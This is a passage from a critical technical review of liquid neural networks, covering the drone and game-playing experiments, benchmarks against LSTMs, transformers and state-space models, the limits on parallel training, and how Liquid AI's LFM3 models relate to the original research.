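(The GRU-ODE is a continuous-time version of the GRU, and the TCN, or temporal convolutional network, applies convolutions over time.)

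On the patio, the CfC succeeded in 27 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 11, a difference too large to attribute to wind or light. When the drone started 20 metres from the chair, twice the training distance, the CfC succeeded in nine of ten flights, the NCP in five and the LSTM in none. In a harder task with three chairs in a row, the CfC completed 70 per cent of runs and the LSTM 30 per cent.

The NCP's result is less clear. Chahine and colleagues wrote that this level of robustness was "exclusive to liquid networks", in both their solver-based and closed-form versions. The NCP did better than the LSTM on the patio and at longer range, but on the lawn the LSTM succeeded in 25 flights and the NCP in 23.

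For each architecture, the team tried up to 40 training configurations and flew the one with the lowest error on recorded data. An architecture's forty flights all tested the same trained network, so they can rule out chance effects of the wind but not a lucky training run. The same laboratory also chose the task, the baselines and the tuning procedure. Testing several independently trained copies of each network would have been more informative than adding flights, and an LSTM with the liquid networks' sparse wiring would have helped to separate the effect of the wiring from that of the neuron model.

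The team attributed the robustness to causality, citing a proof that an LTC is a dynamic causal model, meaning that it has separate mechanisms for outside influences and for influences among its own parts. This is a property of the equation, and it doesn't show that a trained network will attend to the chair instead of the trees. The flight results don't fit the explanation well either, since the proof covers the NCP's neurons but the CfC did better at both urban sites.

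The study also gives a good reason not to rely on maps of the image regions a network responds to. In two of the cases the team presented, the LSTM's convolutional layers detected the chair, but the drone failed to reach it. Someone who saw only the map would have predicted success. The maps were still useful in the three-chair task, where the team used the size of the bright patch to decide when the drone had arrived at a chair.

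### The authors' second look at wiring

In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, Neehal Tumma, Lechner and colleagues tried to separate some of the factors that the car and drone tests had mixed together. They wrote that the reason sparse wiring helps in closed-loop systems is "poorly understood".

A network's recurrent weights form a square table of how strongly each neuron affects every other at the next step. The team simplified this table in two ways. For sparsity, they set randomly chosen entries to zero. For low rank, they built the table by multiplying two thin ones, so all neurons can still affect one another, but only through a few shared patterns. For 64 neurons, a full table has 4,096 entries, while a rank-4 version needs only 2 × 64 × 4 = 512 numbers.

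The networks learned to imitate expert players of the video games Seaquest and Alien and an expert controller for HalfCheetah, and then had to act on their own. In Seaquest, under familiar conditions, CfCs and LSTMs with high rank and little sparsity did best. At high sparsity, the LSTMs did much better than the CfCs. When the team altered the game's images, low-rank CfCs with little sparsity did best. High sparsity did not bring the same robustness.

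This result favors CfCs but casts some doubt on the idea that sparse wiring makes liquid networks robust. The experiment didn't test the worm-inspired layers of an NCP, which are not random and might still help where random sparsity does not.

Tumma and colleagues explain the CfC's robustness largely by properties that are not specific to liquid networks. They found that a CfC's training signal fades faster over time than an LSTM's, a sign that the CfC relies more on recent inputs. In these games the last few frames contain most of what a player needs, and a longer memory can pick up accidental patterns. The CfC's recurrent weights also amplified disturbances less. If this explanation is right, the CfC is robust partly because its memory is short, which would be a handicap in tasks that need a long memory.

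These CfCs did not use continuous time, because they were not given the elapsed time and their time constant was just a gate. Tumma and colleagues pointed out that the benefits of gates were already known.

Simulation made this kind of study possible, since nobody could test every combination of rank, sparsity and architecture in a real car. But simulation is less realistic, so a rule that holds for altered game images may fail in glare, wind or traffic.

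### An outside comparison

Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026), working at institutions in Thailand and Myanmar, compared CfCs with LSTMs in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*. They used the original developers' software but did not help invent the networks. The four tasks were recognizing digits recorded by an event camera (which registers changes in brightness instead of full frames), recognizing sketches from pen strokes, reading handwriting and predicting sepsis in intensive-care patients.

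On complete data the results were close. The CfC was slightly ahead on digits (99.4 against 99.1 per cent), and the LSTM was ahead on sketches (97.0 against 95.8 per cent). The CfC models were smaller on both, with about 2.7 million parameters against 4.5 million for digits and 0.8 million against 1.1 million for sketches. On handwriting, the LSTM got 10.9 per cent of characters wrong and the CfC 12.4 per cent, although Thu and colleagues mistakenly describe the CfC's error as lower. The handwriting comparison was uneven because that LSTM processed the text in both directions and had nearly twice as many parameters.

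The robustness test measured how accurate networks trained on complete data were when part of the input was hidden. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Input hidden | Digits, CfC | Digits, LSTM | Sketches, CfC | Sketches, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.7 | 98.6 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| 30% | 91.8 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 74.3 |
| 50% | 71.7 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| 70% | 39.7 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |

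The CfC was clearly more robust on digits. On sketches, it was worse with 30 per cent of the data missing, equal at 50 per cent and somewhat better at 70 per cent, when both networks performed poorly. Thu and colleagues credit the CfC's continuous-time design with handling the missing data. They did not test that feature separately, for instance by running the same CfC without elapsed time, so the cause is still unknown.

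They also present the sepsis result as a success for the CfC, because its larger version raised only 2 false alarms against the LSTM's 151. But it detected only 10 per cent of the sepsis cases, while the LSTM detected 22 per cent. A higher alarm threshold might have reduced the LSTM's false alarms to a similar number. A proper comparison would count the cases each model detects at the same false-alarm rate.

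Each result comes from a single training run, and Thu and colleagues call for repeated runs, stronger baselines and more varied data. Their networks only classified recorded data and did not control anything, so the comparison cannot confirm or refute the driving and flight results.

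## Speed, scaling and comparisons with transformers and state-space models

The first driving model was "really slow", as Lechner told Quanta Magazine, because the solver had to update the whole network several times for every camera frame. At six solver steps per frame, 1,000 frames take 6,000 updates, and each update needs the result of the one before. Training takes longer because the computer must also work backwards through the updates to find how each parameter affected the error.

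In *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, Razzaq and colleagues give the computation needed to train an LTC as proportional to n·S·k², where n is the number of inputs in the sequence, S the number of solver evaluations per input and k the number of neurons. S can be a handful for smooth equations and thousands for equations in which some parts change much faster than others. The CfC reduces S to 1, which produces the speed-up of one to five orders of magnitude in the CfC paper. The range is wide partly because the gain depends on how many evaluations the rival model's solver needs. Transformers do not use a solver, so this speed-up does not apply to them.

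Researchers outside the team have also misread the comparison. In *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, Zong and colleagues write that CfCs are much faster than LSTMs because CfCs avoid ODE solvers, but LSTMs don't use ODE solvers either. They also report the CfC's training speed-up over an ODE-RNN on hospital data as 160 times in the text and 16 times in a table.

### The limit on parallel computation

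A CfC needs only one update per input, but the updates have to happen in order because its gate and both of its candidate values depend on the previous state. Processing 1,000 inputs therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available.

State-space models escape this because their update is linear. For a single number x, one step has the form x₁ = a₁x₀ + b₁, and two steps combine into

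x₂ = a₂(a₁x₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)·x₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The combined step has the same form as a single step. If the first step halves the state and adds 1, and the second halves it and adds 2, together they quarter the state and add 2.5. One processor can merge steps 1 and 2 while another merges steps 3 and 4. The 1,000 steps become 500, then 250, and after about 10 rounds the computer has the answer, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This doesn't work with a CfC, because an S-shaped function of an S-shaped function does not simplify to another one, so the merged formula grows with each step.

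This parallel method still works when a and b vary with the input, as they do in Mamba, but not when they depend on the state. An LTC neuron whose function f depended only on the input would be linear in its own state, so it could also run in parallel, even with a variable time constant. The feedback in LTCs prevents this, because f also takes the neurons' current states.

Transformers process all positions at once during training but compare each position with the others, so 1,000 positions produce up to a million pairs and 10,000 produce up to 100 million. A recurrent network only carries its state forward, which takes far less memory, but it has to process positions in order. That is hardly a drawback in a car, where frames arrive one at a time anyway, but it is a drawback when training on trillions of words.

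Hasani gave two rather different accounts of scaling in his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Early on, he said that the closed form allowed "billions of neurons next to each other" with the nonlinearity intact. When Labenz later asked how far the original design had actually scaled, Hasani said hundreds of thousands of neurons, "maybe 1,000,000 to 10 million", and conceded that "you cannot parallelize them very effectively", even in closed form.

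The second answer is more credible because it fits the mathematics, and the number of connections also counts against the first. In a fully connected layer, a million neurons have a trillion recurrent connections, and a billion neurons have a million times as many. A network with billions of neurons would therefore need very sparse wiring or a division into many small layers, and it would still have to run sequentially. Hasani added that researchers, including some at his company, are looking for faster ways to run nonlinear recurrences. He also described the existing networks as files of 1 to 25 megabytes that run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Networks that small are arguably more useful for a sensor or a small robot than networks with billions of neurons.

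### Measured speed and accuracy

In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *High-Performance Computing Techniques for Efficient Training and Inference of AI Models*, Gumina (2025) timed LTCs and CfCs on ordinary processors and on up to four graphics processors (GPUs). The four datasets were an artificial wave, phone motion data, motorway traffic and household electricity use. The CfC trained faster than the LTC in every setting, with similar or better accuracy. Both gained most from two GPUs. With more, communication between the GPUs began to reduce the benefit.

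This was a test of data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a copy of the network, trains on different examples and then shares its corrections with the others. The steps within each sequence still run in order, so the limit described above remains. Small networks of any kind can be slowed by communication between GPUs, because they have little computing to do between exchanges. Gumina trained no LSTM, transformer or state-space model, so the thesis supports the CfC over the LTC but not over anything else.

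Zong and colleagues included standard baselines in three small experiments. In the first, an LTC and an LSTM, each with 64 units, predicted the movements of a simulated walking robot. The LTC had about half as many parameters (10,000–12,000 against 20,000–22,000) but took 7–8 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 1–2 seconds for the LSTM. The LSTM's error was slightly lower.

In the second, a custom liquid network with 32 neurons followed a fading wave more closely than a GRU of the same width. Zong and colleagues judged this from plots, used different learning rates for the two networks and did not report training times.

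In the third experiment, a CfC and a GRU, each described as having two layers of 128 units, predicted the condition of intensive-care patients 12 hours ahead. Their accuracy was practically identical. When the networks had to build on their own predictions for five steps, the CfC's error was 10–11 per cent lower. The CfC also used less GPU memory in training, 40 megabytes compared with the GRU's 259, but it was slower, processing 384 examples a second compared with 1,298. With the strongest added noise, the CfC's error rose by about 40 per cent and the GRU's by about 31 per cent, which does not support the robustness claim.

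The reported sizes in this experiment are inconsistent. Zong and colleagues give the CfC 11,000 parameters and the GRU 203,000, but fully connecting 128 units to one another already takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 parameters, so the CfC must have been sparsely wired or smaller than described. The networks were therefore not properly matched. Zong and colleagues also report no tuning or repeated runs for any of the three experiments. It is still plausible that the CfC had fewer parameters and trained more slowly, and the CfCs in the comparison by Thu and colleagues were also smaller than the LSTMs.

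The broadest comparison is the September 2026 benchmark in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*. Razzaq and colleagues tested nearly 30 architectures, each with one layer of width 64 and the same training settings, and trained each network five times on different portions of the data. The tasks were recognizing handwritten digits recorded as events, classifying hospital patients from irregular records, and forecasting readings from electrical equipment and a weather station. For the hospital task, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the time and peak memory for one sequence of 1,024 steps on a GPU.

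| Network | Digits (%) | Hospital score | Equipment error | Weather error | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 96.1 | 0.66 | 0.087 | 2.54 | 15.4 | 0.4 |
| LTC | 93.0 | 0.56 | 0.110 | 1.64 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| Older continuous-time network | 97.5 | 0.67 | 0.107 | 0.93 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| LSTM | 89.2 | 0.52 | 1.251 | 2.36 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| GRU | 91.6 | 0.80 | 0.134 | 1.27 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
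| Transformer | 93.7 | 0.66 | 0.192 | 3.15 | 0.012 | 322 |
| S4 (state-space) | 95.4 | 0.63 | 0.066 | 2.47 | 0.022 | 67 |
| Mamba (state-space) | 95.8 | 0.51 | 0.710 | 2.11 | 0.71 | 45 |

The CfC was the slowest network tested. It took about 700 times as long as S4 and over 1,200 times as long as the transformer, even though the transformer performed more than ten times as many arithmetic operations. The GPU could spread the transformer's work over its many processors, but most of them were idle during the CfC's 1,024 sequential steps.

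The design explains only part of the delay. The LSTM also works step by step and performed twice as many operations as the CfC, yet it finished in a fifth of the time. The CfC was even slower than the LTC, although it was invented to be faster and Gumina measured it as faster. Software overhead is the likely cause, and a better implementation could probably remove much of it. Testing one sequence at a time also puts recurrent networks at a disadvantage, since a GPU can process many sequences in parallel. Better software and parallel processing would narrow the gap to the transformer, but would not close it on long sequences.

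The CfC matched or beat the transformer's accuracy on all four tasks while using less than a megabyte of memory. The result is less impressive because Razzaq and colleagues did not tune the networks individually, and some clearly performed worse for it. The LSTM's error on the equipment data was nine times the GRU's, which looks more like failed training than a real difference between two such similar designs. Razzaq and colleagues also did not equalize parameter counts, rewrote some models themselves and entered models of their own (not in the table). They fairly describe the benchmark as illustrative.

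The older continuous-time network, whose time constant is fixed, scored better than the LTC on all four tasks, although the difference on the equipment data was negligible. Razzaq and colleagues give this result too little attention. They credit input-dependent time constants for this family's good results on irregular data, but if that were the main reason, the LTC should have beaten the older network.

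### Liquid-S4 and the move to linear models

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues had already tried to get around the sequential bottleneck before they had a product to sell. Their Liquid-S4, published at the ICLR conference in 2023, adds a liquid term to S4, a state-space model designed for long sequences. Zong and colleagues give its equation as

x′ = (A + Bu)·x + Bu

where u is the input. Ordinary S4 has only A in the bracket. As in an LTC, the input now helps to decide how fast the state changes, but the equation is still linear in x.

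A version with single numbers and separate steps shows what the extra term does. Let xₖ = (a + b·uₖ)·xₖ₋₁ + b·uₖ and start from zero. After two inputs the state is

x₂ = a·b·u₁ + b·u₂ + b²·u₁·u₂

S4 would produce only the first two terms. The third multiplies the inputs together, so the network can respond to combinations of inputs as well as their weighted sum.

This change removes the S-shaped function that kept the LTC's state within fixed limits. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and a constant input of 1, the state in this simplified version goes from 1 to 2.5 to 4.75 and keeps growing. Liquid-S4 therefore does not automatically have the stability that Sankaranarayanan praised in liquid networks, and training or extra safeguards would have to provide it.

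The team reported that Liquid-S4 averaged 87.32 per cent on Long-Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tasks, and scored 96.78 per cent on recognizing spoken commands from raw audio, with 30 per cent fewer parameters than S4. Zong and colleagues still called the first result state of the art in 2025, but they copied it from the original paper and did not run the model against newer ones. Razzaq and colleagues left Liquid-S4 out of their benchmark. They also contradict themselves by stating in their text that it trains in parallel but listing it in their table of computing costs as not doing so. The equation supports the text, since a linear update allows the merging described earlier.

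Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that Liquid-S4 introduced input-dependent state-space models about a year and a half before Mamba made them popular. Liquid-S4 did come first, as Mamba appeared in December 2023, but that doesn't show that Mamba drew on it or that the liquid version works better. Liquid-S4's inventors did not build their later language models on it.

### What Liquid AI sells

Hasani, Lechner, Rus and a fourth co-founder spun Liquid AI out of MIT's computer science laboratory in 2023, with Hasani as chief executive. An early Boston Globe article, summarized by MIT News, quoted him as promising "the same capabilities with a much smaller representation". The company also hired specialists in rival designs, including Jimmy Smith, who had brought the parallel merging of steps to state-space models, and two people who had worked on convolutional language models. Hasani described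 all their designs as linear systems, unlike his own.

The press has mostly treated Liquid AI's products as a continuation of the worm-inspired research. PYMNTS's *Tiny Neural Networks Could Slash Computing Costs for Business AI* reported that the company's networks need "only dozens of neurons to guide drones and vehicles". MIT News' *AI Costs Too Much. The Reckoning Is Here*, a summary of an October 2026 Forbes article, quotes Forbes as saying that the company is building "liquid neural networks that process data more efficiently". But the company's liquid foundation models (LFMs) are language and multimodal models, and those in the LFM2 generation have between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters.

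Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), from later the same month, lists what is inside the newest generation. The LFM3 models share a design with 24 layers:

- 13 gated short convolutions, which combine each token (a word or piece of a word) with the six before it
- 5 layers of sliding-window attention, which look at a window of 256 tokens
- 6 layers of global attention, the standard transformer kind, which can look at the entire text

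None of these layers is an LTC or a CfC. A short convolution multiplies a few neighbouring tokens by trained weights, and gates computed from the input control how much of the result passes through. It has no differential equation, time constant or state that evolves from step to step. Stacked together, the 13 convolutions reach back only 13 × 6 = 78 tokens, so a model that accepts 256,000 must rely on attention to use tokens further back.

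The company's models have also become more like transformers over time. Hasani said gated convolutions made up 70 to 80 per cent of the earlier networks but make up 54 per cent of LFM3. To make the models more capable, the engineers tried replacing some convolutions with other components, and sliding-window attention gave the best balance of quality and speed.

Forbes was therefore right that the models can run on laptops and phones, but wrong to call them liquid neural networks in the sense used in the research papers. Razzaq and colleagues more carefully write of "liquid-inspired architectures". That term fits the company's history, though it could suggest a closer technical relationship than there is.

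The products do show that the company can build good small models. In Liquid AI's own tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 averaged 49.4 points against 47.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which is more than five times as large. LFM3 was well ahead in several tests of using tools and websites, and well behind on scientific knowledge. Liquid AI chose the tests and trained the model on 22 trillion tokens, so architecture is only part of the explanation. Any contribution from the architecture comes from convolutions and attention, so the result is not evidence that liquid neurons scale.

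Hasani is open about the change. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "scaling laws define architecture", meaning that the larger a network becomes, the less built-in structure it should have. In his view, simple matrix multiplication suits models with trillions of parameters, while recurrence, gates and other special features help smaller and more specialized ones. This is a reasonable argument for using transformers in the largest models. It is less convincing for LFM3, which is tiny for a language model and so should benefit from built-in structure. The argument works better for audio, where Hasani still considers recurrent networks very powerful, and for tasks with little data.

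He also pointed out that nobody at the company chose the design by hand. To remove human bias, including his own, an automated search tried combinations of some 50 to 100 components on real devices and scored them on speed, memory and about 100 quality tests. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) says that for the previous generation, the search repeatedly selected gated short convolutions with a few attention layers. Adding state-space or linear-attention components within the same limits on speed and memory "does not improve aggregate quality" and usually makes the models perform worse on the devices.

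This is a good defence of the products, but it is also some of the strongest evidence against scaling up the original idea, because few companies have had more reason to keep liquid neurons in their models. However, the search rewarded speed on ordinary processors, so it does not rule out that a nonlinear recurrent network could be more accurate if speed were not a constraint.

According to Hasani, input-dependent gating survives from the earlier liquid networks. He counts the gated convolution among the company's "liquid computational blocks" and regards input dependence as one of the team's fundamental discoveries. But the LSTM's forget gate already depended on the input, and its value determines how long the memory lasts. By the formula that Razzaq and colleagues give, a gate value of 0.9 corresponds to a memory of about 10 steps and a value of 0.5 to about 2. The gates in LFM3's convolutions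 change only how strongly a token counts. The window stays at seven tokens whatever the input, so the convolutions lack the input-dependent memory length that gave liquid networks their name.
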